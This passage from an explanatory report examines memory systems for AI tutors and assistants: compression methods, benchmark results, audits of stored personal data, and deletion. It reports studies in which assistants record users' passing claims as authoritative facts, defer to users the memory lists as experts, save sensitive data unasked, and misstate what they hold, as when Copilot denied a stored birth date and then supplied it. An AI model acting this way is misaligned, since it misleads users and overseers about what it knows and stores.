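When a segment ends, a language model reads it once and writes a set of records. Each record has a type, such as fact, preference, event, constraint or failure pattern, and a statement that makes sense on its own, so the model replaces "she" with a name and "yesterday" with a date. The model also adds topics, times and a link to the original messages, and it passes a short list of names and references to the next segment. The software only adds records. If two records conflict, the model that writes the answer has instructions to prefer the more recent one.

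To answer a question, a language model first plans what to look for. Ordinary software then searches the records, the original messages, and the indexes of people, topics and dates, and merges the results into one ranking. LycheeMemory keeps the original messages, so it reduces how much the model reads but not how much the company stores about Maya.

Li and colleagues compared accuracy and cost using GPT-4.1-Mini. TiMem, one of the other systems, consolidates conversations in a time-based hierarchy. The token counts for the full history are the approximate lengths of the conversations.

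| Method | LoCoMo accuracy | Tokens to build | Tokens per question | LongMemEval-S accuracy | Tokens to build | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.8% | 0 | about 16,000 | 66.2% | 0 | about 115,000 |
| A-Mem | 68.8% | 1,459,900 | 5,560 | 71.6% | 1,264,300 | 15,460 |
| TiMem | 83.8% | 489,500 | 10,710 | 75.8% | 620,900 | 11,360 |
| LycheeMemory V2 | 89.2% | 204,100 | 4,010 | 92.2% | 304,700 | 8,880 |

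The developers ran these tests themselves, and the advantage depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o-Mini, LycheeMemory scored 78.8% on LongMemEval-S, only one percentage point above the next best system.

The experiments that changed one part of the system at a time are more useful to someone designing a tutor. Replacing the detailed records with summaries reduced the tokens needed to build the memory on LoCoMo from 204,100 to 99,700, but accuracy fell from 89.2% to 80.8%, and by nearly 13 points on questions about time. Processing every exchange separately used four times as many tokens and was also less accurate, at 81.9%. The largest loss came from removing the steps that merge, re-rank and diversify the search results, which cut accuracy to 66.6% even though the stored records were the same.

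Batching would save less for Maya's tutor than it does on LoCoMo, where segments average 5.8 exchanges. LycheeMemory is designed to produce segments of about 600 tokens. If Maya sends 20 messages in a 6,000-token session, each exchange averages about 300 tokens, so most of her segments would contain two. At the LongMemEval-S rate, building a memory of her year would take about 1.9 million tokens, as many as rereading the whole year two or three times.

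### Memory inside the model

The methods described so far all produce text that the model must read. RPMem instead converts a history into adjustments to the model's parameters, so the history takes up no room in the context window.

One network reads a session and compresses it into an array of numbers, q, whose size is the same for a long session as for a short one. A second component, the gate, combines this array with the memory of all earlier sessions, h:

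new h = z × h + (1 − z) × q

Here z is a number between 0 and 1 that the gate calculates separately for each position in the array. If z were always 0.9, the first session's share of a position would fall to 35% after ten more sessions. The gate learns from examples when to retain more. In one analysis, sessions that introduced a new area of the user's preferences stayed in memory longer than sessions that only added detail, and after 60 updates their surviving share was 6.6 times as large.

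Finally, a decoder turns h into a small set of changes to the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained the system so that the changed model, without the session's text, would predict nearly the same next words as the unchanged model given that text. After training, the system can add a session in 0.043 seconds and then discard the conversation.

On PERMA, a benchmark of user preferences that develop over many sessions, RPMem with Qwen3-8B answered 85.5% of questions correctly. The same model got about 72.5% when it read the full history. Simply averaging the session arrays gave 45.5%, so most of the benefit depended on the learned gate. On another benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, RPMem was again the best method tested but reached only 40.2%.

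RPMem saves context and time but not storage. Its memory occupied 36.6 MiB after one session and the same after 64, while the plain text of those 64 sessions took up only 0.138 MiB. Maya would have to study for about ten years before the text of her sessions took up as much space as the memory. With RPMem, the model reads no historical tokens. For histories of about 32,000 tokens, it needed an average of 0.055 seconds to process a question, compared with 4.3 seconds when it read the full history.

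This method has drawbacks for a tutor. The same changes to the parameters slightly reduced the model's general abilities, including its score on school mathematics problems, from 75.2% to 73.8%. The company also needs access to the parameters, which rules out most commercial models. Nobody can inspect the array to check whether it contains the sign error. Zhao and colleagues accept that explicitly stored memory remains valuable for questions that require precise evidence and a source.

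### One of Maya's sessions, compressed two ways

A 2,000-token profile compresses Maya's year of sessions by 360 to 1. If the profile were split equally among the sessions, each would get about 17 tokens, or 12 words.

Suppose that on Tuesday 6 October she solves three one-step equations without help. She then expands −2(x − 3) as −2x − 6 and −3(x − 4) as −3x − 12. She asks the tutor to draw it instead of explaining. She says she has ADHD and would like shorter exercises, and that she did no practice because her parents are getting divorced. A language model asked for a brief summary might write:

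"Maya was confident with simple equations but found brackets harder. She responded well to diagrams and shorter exercises. She has had a difficult week at home."

Fact extraction might produce five entries instead:

- Solves one-step equations such as x + 7 = 12 without help (6 October).
- Loses the sign when expanding after a minus: −2(x − 3) became −2x − 6.
- Prefers diagrams to explanations in words.
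- Has ADHD and asked for shorter exercises.
- Parents are divorcing; did no practice in the week of 6 October.

At about 20 tokens each, these entries take 100 tokens, and 120 sessions like this one would produce 12,000, six times the limit. The software therefore has to merge entries. If Maya makes the sign error in 15 sessions, the 15 entries can become one with a count and a recent example. By June, the two profiles might contain the following:

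| Item | Profile from rolling summaries | Profile from extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sign error | Reduced to "finds brackets harder" | Survives, with an example |
| One-step equations mastered | Survives in general terms | Survives |
| Prefers diagrams | Survives | Survives |
| ADHD diagnosis | Lost, but "shorter exercises" survives | Survives in full |
| Parents' divorce | Blurred at first, probably gone by June | Survives unless a rule removes it |

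The summary lost the most useful item, the sign error, and happened to remove the two most sensitive ones, a child's diagnosis and her parents' separation. Extraction kept all three with equal accuracy. Different instructions would change both results. A designer could tell the summariser to quote every error exactly, or have the software filter out family matters before storing anything.

A rule that drops whatever Maya mentioned only once would remove the divorce, but it would also remove the ADHD entry and with it the shorter exercises. With record types like those in LycheeMemory, the software can instead label the missed week as an event and the shorter exercises as a constraint, then let events expire after a month and keep constraints until someone changes them.

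A profile can combine several methods. Sixty mastery estimates, at about eight tokens each, would take 480 tokens. Twenty recurring errors with examples might take 500, and preferences and standing needs another 200. That leaves about 800 tokens for short summaries of the last ten sessions, which the software could replace as new ones arrive.

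## What does compressed memory lose or get wrong?

A memory can fit within its token limit and still mislead the tutor that reads it. Researchers test for this by loading a long history into a memory system one session at a time, then asking questions about it. One language model answers using what the memory returns, and a second model, the judge, compares each answer with an answer key.

### The two standard benchmarks

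LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about ten invented conversations. The conversations don't contain answers to 446 of these questions, and a system can get full marks on them by replying that no information is available. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) leaves such questions out of its main results because this scoring rule rewards a memory system for losing content. When Terranova and colleagues ran A-Mem with a small Llama model, it scored 65 out of 100 on the unanswerable questions and less than 4 on every other type.

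LongMemEval contains 500 questions, each about a separate chat history. They test whether an assistant can recall single facts, combine information from several sessions, reason about dates, keep track of updated facts, and recognise when the history has no answer.

The best scores leave little room for improvement. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo for a system that keeps a timeline of events, a graph of people and projects, and a curated set of facts. The system declines to answer if it can't cite evidence it has opened. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 93.8% on LoCoMo with no selection, from pasting the whole conversation into the prompt of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from the previous generation.

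LoCoMo scores have little room to rise because part of the answer key is wrong. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 errors in the 1,540 answerable questions, so a perfect system would score about 93.6%. One answer requires "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the caption only a red sports car. The usual judge is also lenient towards vague answers. It caught about 89% of specific mistakes, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of vague, on-topic answers that missed every detail. A tutor that remembered only that Maya "finds brackets harder" might do well on such a test.

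Both benchmarks also rarely test what a tutor most needs to do, which is to combine evidence from many sessions. Maya's sign error, for example, is spread over 15 sessions. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Recall to Forgetting* that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's require evidence from at most two.

### A harder test, with updates and deletions

Uddin and colleagues built a benchmark, Memora, around facts that accumulate and change. It has ten invented professionals, such as software engineers and designers. A program simulates changes in each person's preferences, activities and goals, and records what the memory should contain after every session. Language models then turn the simulation into dialogue. Three models check each conversation, and people check a 5% sample.

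Memora's histories cover a week, a month or a quarter, and average 155, 615 and 1,991 sessions per person, respectively. Maya's whole year has 120 sessions, fewer than the average one-week history. Roughly a third of the changes to memory update or delete something instead of adding to it. In the quarterly histories, a question depends on 28 earlier sessions on average, and in one case on 309.

The 600 questions are of three kinds. Remembering questions ask for stored information, such as the current version of a project summary. Reasoning questions require a calculation or judgement, such as working out how much of a monthly budget is left. Recommending questions ask for a suggestion that fits the person's current tastes.

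The scoring penalises outdated facts. If C is the share of required current facts that an answer includes, and O is the share of outdated facts that it wrongly uses, then

score = max(0, C − w × O),

where w is the number of outdated facts to avoid divided by the total number of facts to check. Suppose Maya liked diagrams until January and now prefers written steps. A good practice plan would cover brackets after a minus sign, use written steps and leave out diagrams. With two current facts and one outdated one, w = 1/3. A plan that gets both current facts right but also adds diagrams scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, where an ordinary test would give it full marks.

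Uddin and colleagues tested four language models that read as much of the history as fit in their context windows, and six memory systems that all used GPT-4o mini to write answers. Three judge models voted on each fact and agreed with human reviewers 88.3% of the time. The table gives scores out of 100 for the weekly, monthly and quarterly histories, in that order.

| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
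|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 26.1 / 21.1 / 19.2 | 50.2 / 50.3 / 48.9 | 6.0 / 2.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.5 / 19.4 / 21.3 | 43.6 / 39.0 / 44.0 | 6.7 / 3.0 / 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 20.4 / 21.4 / 17.3 | 45.1 / 45.9 / 52.6 | 6.7 / 4.0 / 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 / 19.9 / 23.4 | 54.8 / 51.1 / 53.4 | 4.7 / 0.0 / 1.0 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 / 41.9 / 40.8 | 35.0 / 37.5 / 35.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 / 5.0 |
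| LangMem | 71.2 / 42.0 / 39.1 | 48.9 / 44.1 / 33.9 | 30.0 / 14.0 / 11.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 / 21.1 / 19.9 | 52.6 / 36.2 / 38.5 | 16.0 / 0.0 / 2.0 |
| MemoBase | 43.6 / 20.1 / 15.2 | 68.9 / 58.5 / 45.6 | 18.0 / 7.0 / 1.0 |
| MemoryOS | 51.8 / 29.8 / 25.1 | 62.6 / 48.5 / 44.0 | 20.7 / 6.0 / 5.5 |
| Nemori | 65.1 / 44.1 / 33.8 | 52.8 / 45.9 / 41.7 | 18.7 / 0.0 / 6.5 |

The memory systems scored much higher than the plain models on remembering over a week, but most had lost about half of that score by the end of the quarter. Reasoning scores were low throughout. Letting the four models think before answering made little difference on average, though it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's monthly recommending score from 39.0 to 60.9.

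As histories grew, the memory systems relied more on facts that no longer held. Outdated facts lowered their combined score on the three tasks by an average of 18.2 points out of 300 with week-long histories and 29.5 points with quarter-long histories. The penalty shrank for the plain models, but only because long histories overflowed their context windows and the old facts dropped out.

All these models are now old, and the weakest one wrote the memory systems' answers, so the scores are a poor guide to what a new product could achieve. The pattern of errors is more informative. Uddin and colleagues checked by hand 75 wrong answers from the best memory system, 25 for each task. Incomplete retrieval explained 18 of the remembering errors and all 25 of the reasoning errors. Outdated preferences explained 16 of the 25 recommending errors.

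### Lost and buried details

Some details disappear when the software writes the memory. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, checked whether individual facts from conversations survived in the entries that different systems wrote. MemoryOS kept 98.4% of the facts intact. Memory-R2, which learned in training what to store, kept 72.6% intact. It lost part of the content of another 14.8% and most of the content of 6.0%, and it stored no entry for the remaining 6.6%.

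Yet a tutor can keep a fact and still fail to find it. When He and colleagues gave the right entries directly to the answering model, LightMem and MAGMA did almost as well as with the original messages, but they did far worse in normal use, when they had to find the entries themselves. The software had split evidence across entries, mixed it with unrelated material or reworded it so that it no longer resembled the question. For example, if it had reworded "−2(x − 3) became −2x − 6" as "accuracy issues in algebra", a search prompted by Maya's next problem with brackets might miss it. *EvalMem* (2026) likewise attributes more failures to retrieval than to any other stage.

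### Old facts that override new ones

Better search would not fix every error involving outdated facts. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 LongMemEval questions, and it still got 36 wrong. For 16 of those, AI judges from two model families agreed that it had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human reviewers tended to attribute errors to this cause less often, so 16 is probably an upper limit.

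Fan and colleagues then wrote scenarios that provoke specific mistakes. In some, a fact that comes up often overrides a correct one that comes up rarely. This could happen with Maya's profile, since 15 sessions mention her sign error and perhaps only two record that she has overcome it. In others, a fact changes but a conclusion drawn from it does not. A tutor might record that Maya can now expand brackets and still follow a lesson plan that postpones that topic.

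The researchers' own system, StateMem, records which entries depend on which others and flags the dependent ones for rechecking when something changes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it answered 36.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative, but it still got nearly two-thirds of them wrong.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on STALE, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant notices that an earlier fact no longer holds. The model scored 69.8% with the history pasted into its prompt and between 36.4% and 56.5% with a memory system, depending on which of four it used.

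### Overconfident and irrelevant notes

A memory entry can also be wrong from the start. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, built a benchmark called PASB to test what happens when an assistant saves a dubious claim. Each of its 1,600 tasks begins with a five-message chat in which a user makes the claim. The user then asks three neutral questions in a new chat, where the assistant has only the notes it chose to write from the first. In one task, the user insists that clearing out a cluttered room should never mean throwing anything away, and the assistant saves this as a preferred method. When the user later asks for a guide for a client, the assistant tells the client to catalogue every item.

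Mao and colleagues tested 16 models in two agent programs. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note stated the claim more authoritatively than the user had, for example by recording a passing opinion as an established fact. In 25.0%, the note omitted that the claim came from the user. If Maya said "I'm hopeless at fractions" after one bad quiz, such a note would read "Struggles with fractions".

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. The assistants chose what to save, so part of the gap could be due to claims they would have relied on anyway. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points between runs of the same task with and without the saved claim. The latest models in four families relied on such claims less often, but still more than twice as often with a saved note (40.8%) as without one (16.8%).

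Saved claims also affected questions in unrelated areas, where they should have had no influence. The rates there were 43.4% with a note and 17.8% without. In the same way, a tutor with a note that Maya dislikes fractions might make her geometry easier too. Flattering notes are also risky. *PersistBench* (2026), the source of half of PASB's material, describes models that defer to a user's mistaken opinion because the memory lists the user as an expert.

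### When a simple baseline does better

Several of these errors arise because software rewrites the history. Plain retrieval avoids that step by searching the original messages.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, compared plain retrieval with six systems that build summaries, extracted facts or linked notes. Plain retrieval answered 78.0% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly, while the best memory system, LightMem, answered 64.0%. On BEAM-100K, a benchmark with a wider range of questions, the lead was only 56.2 to 53.9. Plain retrieval remained strongest overall when every system used the same search methods and limits on retrieved text.

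He et al. reached a similar result with 11 memory systems, three benchmarks and three answering models. The memory systems beat a two-search version of plain retrieval in only nine of the 99 comparisons, and never by more than 3.9 percentage points. None of those nine was on LongMemEval.

The result depends on some conditions:

- **The search has to be good.** With a weaker embedding model, plain retrieval in Zhou and colleagues' test fell from 78.0% to 63.2%, just below LightMem.
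- **There has to be room for the messages.** Some memory systems were competitive when the answering model could read very little text, because a compact entry holds more facts per token.
- **The answer has to be somewhere in the messages.** Memory systems did better on LongMemEval's unanswerable questions, by 76.7% to 70.0%, though with 30 such questions that is a difference of two. Their largest gains in He and colleagues' test came on MINT-Eval, which has more questions that combine scattered or conflicting information.

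Pasting in the whole history is simpler still, but its results vary widely. With this method, a small Qwen model that could read at most 100,000 tokens scored 22.2% on LongMemEval in Zhou and colleagues' test. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51.0% without reasoning before it answered in Goel and colleagues' test, and 84.0% with a little reasoning in He and colleagues' test. The prompts and judges also differed, so scores from separate papers are a poor basis for choosing a system.

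The length of the history also matters. On versions of BEAM with 500,000 and a million tokens, Goel and colleagues could paste in only the most recent part of the history, which gave a score of about 30%, compared with 44% to 60% for the memory systems. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), from Salesforce, found that pasting worked best for the first 30 conversations and remained practical up to about 150. By that count, Maya's tutor could manage without a memory system for her first year, though her sessions may be longer than the benchmark's and the costs calculated earlier would still apply.

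In Goel and colleagues' tests of recall, the memory systems used between 1,200 and 12,000 tokens per question, while pasting used between 98,000 and 238,000, which raises its price. But Mem0 was much slower. It took 813 seconds per LongMemEval question, nearly all of it to build the memory, while pasting took less than three. A tutor could build its memory once and use it for many questions, so the delay would matter less for Maya than it does in the benchmark.

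The simple baseline is a problem for a children's tutor because it works by keeping everything. HippoRAG 2 and MilaMem, which scored highest on the long versions of BEAM, also return the original text. A company that followed this evidence would store Maya's diagnosis and her parents' divorce in her own words, along with every wrong answer.

### "Struggles with fractions"

Suppose Maya gets most of her fraction exercises wrong in March, and the tutor saves the entry "Struggles with fractions". By May she can do them. None of the studies described here tested a tutor with an outdated label, so we can only infer its effect on a student, but it is fairly clear how the label could persist.

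A knowledge-tracing estimate corrects itself as long as Maya gets exercises. With the slip, guess and learning rates used earlier, three right answers in a row raise an estimate from 0.10 to 0.43, then 0.81, then 0.96. A sentence in a profile stays the same until software rewrites it. It can also keep the tutor from seeing evidence that it is wrong, because a tutor that reads "struggles with fractions" may offer easier problems or avoid the topic. Maya would need three weeks to produce those three answers at one suitable exercise a week, but at one a month she would need until July, and would meanwhile be practising work she had already mastered.

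She or her teacher could tell the tutor that the label is wrong, but this often fails. Goel and colleagues made 164 requests to change a stored fact. A request succeeded only if the assistant had known the old fact and afterwards gave only the updated answer to questions that depended on that fact. The best two systems each succeeded six times (3.7%). Some of the systems have editing features that the test could not access. The standard was also strict, but it is the right one for a tutor, since correcting the label does little good if the easy exercises chosen because of it remain in the plan.

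Mao and colleagues' experiments, all with the model MiniMax-M3, suggest which corrections might work better. In one of the agent programs, the share of later answers that relied on a claim fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation. Asking the assistant to edit or delete the note reduced the share to 30.3%. Telling the assistant to treat every note as unverified worked best, reducing it to 27.8%. An entry such as "4 of 10 right on adding fractions, 12 March" would be easier for the tutor to question than "Struggles with fractions" because it includes a date and something to check.

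Researchers have studied such repairs less than storage and search. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent memory and related topics, and found that they concentrate on accumulating and retrieving information rather than on governing, recovering or giving it up. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete count. They report that researchers do study how to revise an entry, but not how to update everything derived from it. The rarest capability is rollback, which for Maya would mean finding and undoing the choices the tutor made while it still relied on the label.

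## What do today's assistants store about people, and does deleting it work?

Researchers outside the companies have two main ways to find out what a commercial assistant remembers. They can ask users to donate copies of their data, or they can open accounts, tell the assistant invented facts and check later which ones it still produces. Two studies from 2026 used donated ChatGPT data, and a third tested five assistants with invented people.

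### What ChatGPT saved about 80 adults

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed such copies from 80 adults, mostly in Europe and the United States, each with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations. The files record every use of ChatGPT's memory tool and the message just before it. Sixty-five participants had memory entries, 2,050 in all.

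For 96% of the entries, the user had apparently not asked ChatGPT to remember anything. Dash and colleagues searched the preceding messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found them in only 84 cases. They would have missed requests worded differently, but probably too few to change the overall finding. OpenAI's documentation did say that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

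The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o, label the contents. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of entries. This is almost certainly too low as a legal estimate, because the GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Even "prefers diagrams" is personal data if it is stored in Maya's account. In a check of 100 entries, the model's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

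The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Such data appeared in 7% of entries, but 54% of the people who had any memories had at least one such entry, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI said in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked.

According to the study, 52% of entries contained psychological information, though it was usually less intimate than that sounds. The largest group, at 73% of these entries, was "desires", which includes ordinary preferences and goals, so a liking for diagrams would count. Emotions made up 14%. Some entries were very personal, such as one about a user's fear of failure when making career decisions.

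Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said, but the figure measures word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memory entries. When they compared each entry only with the message that had triggered it, the overlap was 47%. Word overlap is also a weak test of accuracy, because "Maya drops the minus sign" and "Maya no longer drops the minus sign" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings.

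GPT-4o's ratings are more informative. It judged that 77% of entries stated or paraphrased something in the history, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% had weak support or none. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the low ratings were unfair, because the information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. But if the rate held for a tutor, a profile with 100 entries would contain about nine doubtful ones. (Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that rewords messages so that they reveal less about the sender.)

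### Health remarks in chats and in memory

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a larger study of one sensitive subject, used 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 adults in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated in February 2026. The data also included 7,051 memory entries from 766 of these people. About 95% of the entries followed no detectable request, close to the earlier result.

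Llama 3.3, an open language model, scored the risk of every conversation and every entry from 1 (no personal health information) to 5 (a patient number or a stigmatised condition). The scale puts mental health in the top group, so Maya's remark about ADHD might well score 5. The two researchers checked 200 of the model's decisions and agreed with 94%.

The table compares chats with memory. The last two rows are recalculated from the study's counts as shares of all conversations and all entries.

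| | Conversations | Memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| No personal health information (score 1) | 78.9% | 81.7% |
| High or extreme risk (scores 4 and 5) | 3.62% | 3.63% |
| Mainly about symptoms | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Mainly about a stigmatised condition | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Zaman and Hoque conclude that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk information. Their figures don't support this, since the high-risk share was practically the same in memory as in the comparison data. Symptoms, which tend to be temporary, were about half as common in memory. They also report that 41% of the entries contained health disclosures, although 82% received the score for no personal health information. Most of that 41% were details such as age, gender or occupation, which in many cases probably had little to do with health.

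The absolute numbers are more useful to someone designing a tutor. There were 6,532 high-risk conversations but only 256 high-risk memory entries, about one for every 26 conversations. Most sensitive remarks therefore stayed only in the stored chats, and a person who checked just the list of memories would have missed nearly all of them.

Entries could also make a passing problem look like a lasting trait. In one example, which the researchers altered to protect the user, ChatGPT recorded that the person "experiences a persistent dry cough". A later reader couldn't tell from this entry whether the cough lasted a week or a year. Maya's bad week could likewise become a permanent record of a "difficult home situation".

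Both studies cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, not the running summary that has since become the default. As far as Zaman and Hoque can tell, the files users can now download no longer include memory entries. If that is right, nobody can repeat either study on the new system with donated data.

### Five assistants and two invented people

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tried the other approach in June and July 2026. They invented two people and gave each 83 attributes, including a favourite food, a failed exam, a medical condition and a Social Security number. They chose unusual values so that an assistant's later correct answer would probably come from memory rather than a guess. Then they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika.

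The test had four steps:

1. A program held about 13 conversations per person with each assistant, in which the attributes came up naturally during tasks such as writing an email.
2. The researchers deleted the chat history but left the assistant's separate memory alone.
3. They looked at the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?" and then asked about each attribute by name. They also tried indirect requests, such as tasks that needed the information.
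4. They deleted everything the settings allowed, waited 48 hours and asked again.

They repeated this with pasted documents that happened to contain phrases like "remember this". Across all variations, the study included about 3,800 sessions. A language model judged whether each answer revealed the true value, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 99% of a sample of 500.

After the chats were deleted, ChatGPT still had 81% of the 83 attributes, Replika about 59%, Copilot 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. These figures count every attribute that appeared on the memory page or in an answer to a direct question. ChatGPT kept all the financial details and life events. Claude, which kept the least overall, also kept every financial detail.

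According to the abstract, visible memory shows "around 20%" less than the assistants store. This figure could easily mislead because it is a difference in percentage points. The next table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method found after ordinary conversations.

| Assistant | Memory page | "What do you remember about me?" | Questions about each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
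| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Average | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

The memory page showed 20.7% of the attributes on average, while asking the assistant specific questions uncovered 41.9%, so a user who read the page would have seen only about half of what the assistant could tell them. Results varied widely between assistants. Claude's page showed as many attributes as the questions found, while the pages for Gemini and Copilot showed none.

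OpenAI acknowledges that its memory summary may leave out details, so a parent cannot rely on it to check what the assistant has stored. Asking the assistant is also unreliable. In one test, Copilot answered that it had no record of a birth date, then supplied the date in response to an indirect request.

Pasted text made the assistants store more. Copilot stored 65% of the attributes, up from 40%, and Claude stored 47%, up from 31%. Claude kept no names, email addresses or similar identifiers from ordinary conversation, but it kept half of them when they were in a pasted document with memory phrases. A student could cause this by accident, for example by pasting in a teacher's email that begins "Please remember that Maya has extra time in tests".

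### What was left after deletion

Deleting everything reduced what the assistants revealed, but the effect varied greatly. The figures below are the percentage of answers to specific questions that revealed the true value. They are lower than the storage figures because an attribute counted as stored if the assistant revealed it even once. The researchers had already deleted the chats when they measured the figures in the "before" columns.

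| Assistant | Ordinary chats: before | After | Pasted text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

After ordinary chats, ChatGPT could still produce details such as a bowel disease, drug use and a break with the user's parents. With Copilot, deletion made almost no difference in one condition and removed nearly everything in the other. This looks more like a process that sometimes fails or runs late than a fixed policy.

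Timing may explain much of this. Jarin and colleagues waited two days, but OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat and warns that memory changes can take time to spread through its systems. Repeating the test after 31 days would show whether the data was just slow to disappear. Until someone does that, the study is strong evidence that deletion doesn't take effect promptly, but weaker evidence that it never does.

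The small percentages may reflect guessing rather than memory, since an assistant can guess some attributes, such as gender or country. Claude's 0.6%, for example, is only about three answers in 500. Gemini's option to delete all memories was missing when the researchers tried to use it, so they deleted its chats instead. The study also covered only two invented people and used free accounts.

None of these three audits covers a minor's account. The donated data came from adults, and the invented people had adult lives, with jobs, visas and bank accounts. The audits therefore can't show whether an assistant stores less about teenagers or deletes their data more reliably.

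### Why one remark is hard to remove

Suppose Maya tells her tutor, "My parents are getting divorced, so I didn't practise this week," and later wants the remark gone. By then the application may hold it in many forms:

- the message itself, and the tutor's sympathetic reply
- a memory entry such as "parents are divorcing"
- a sentence in a summary of the week, or an inference such as "low motivation"
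- the embeddings that let the software search for any of these
- a lesson plan with shorter sessions "while things are hard at home"
- logs and backup copies.

A company has to remove each of these separately, and the later ones may not contain the word "divorce". OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat where they first mentioned the information, then check the summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button makes the subject come up less often but deletes nothing. Turning memory off leaves the chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

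Numerical records cause a different problem, because a tutor that stores only its latest estimate of a skill holds very little about the learner but can't undo the effect of any single answer. With the earlier knowledge-tracing figures, a wrong answer followed by a right one takes Maya's estimate from 0.40 to 0.62. If she has the wrong answer deleted, the estimate should become 0.79, the value after the right answer alone. The software can calculate this only if it has kept the right answer.

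Memory stored in a model's parameters is even harder to delete. RPMem, described earlier, blends all of a user's sessions into one array, and nobody can separate out a single session. To remove one, the company would have to rebuild the array from the remaining sessions, which it may have discarded. If the company has also used a chat to train a general model, deleting it fully requires machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data. The methods that take less computation only approximate this, and researchers have sometimes recovered the "forgotten" data afterwards.

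### Erasing a message and its traces

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) proposes a method for conversations stored as text, and begins with failures in real products. Ohrimenko asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, but it came up again in the next exchange. In Copilot, she removed a fact from the saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it, but a later answer referred to it because the original chat was still there. In Gemini, she deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed that the user lived there.

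Her method, DeLLM, relies on provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from. Whenever the model writes a reply, the software notes which earlier messages were in the context window. If message m was there, the reply might contain something from m. Any later reply that used that reply might contain it too, and so on. The full set of messages to delete is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its context.

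Here is how this would work with Maya:

| Message | Content | Earlier messages in context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya mentions the divorce | |
| 2 | Tutor sympathises | 1 |
| 3 | Maya asks for a plan for the week | |
| 4 | Tutor suggests three short sessions because of the situation at home | 1, 3 |
| 5 | Maya asks how to expand −2(x − 3) | |
| 6 | Tutor explains the signs | 5 |
| 7 | Maya asks to move Thursday's session | |
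| 8 | Tutor moves it to a day that may be calmer at home | 4, 7 |

To delete message 1, the software follows the links forward. Replies 2 and 4 used message 1 directly, and reply 8 used reply 4, so the software deletes 1, 2, 4 and 8 and keeps the explanation about signs. A search for "divorce" would have missed reply 8 and possibly reply 4.

Under this rule, deleting Maya's first message in most chat applications would also delete every reply after it, because these applications include the previous exchange every time, so each reply depends on the one before. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model no more than five earlier messages, chosen because their embeddings are similar to the new question's. A summary of the whole year would bring the problem back, since it depends on every message. Ohrimenko suggests rewriting such a summary from the remaining messages whenever one of its sources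 is deleted, which again requires keeping the sources.

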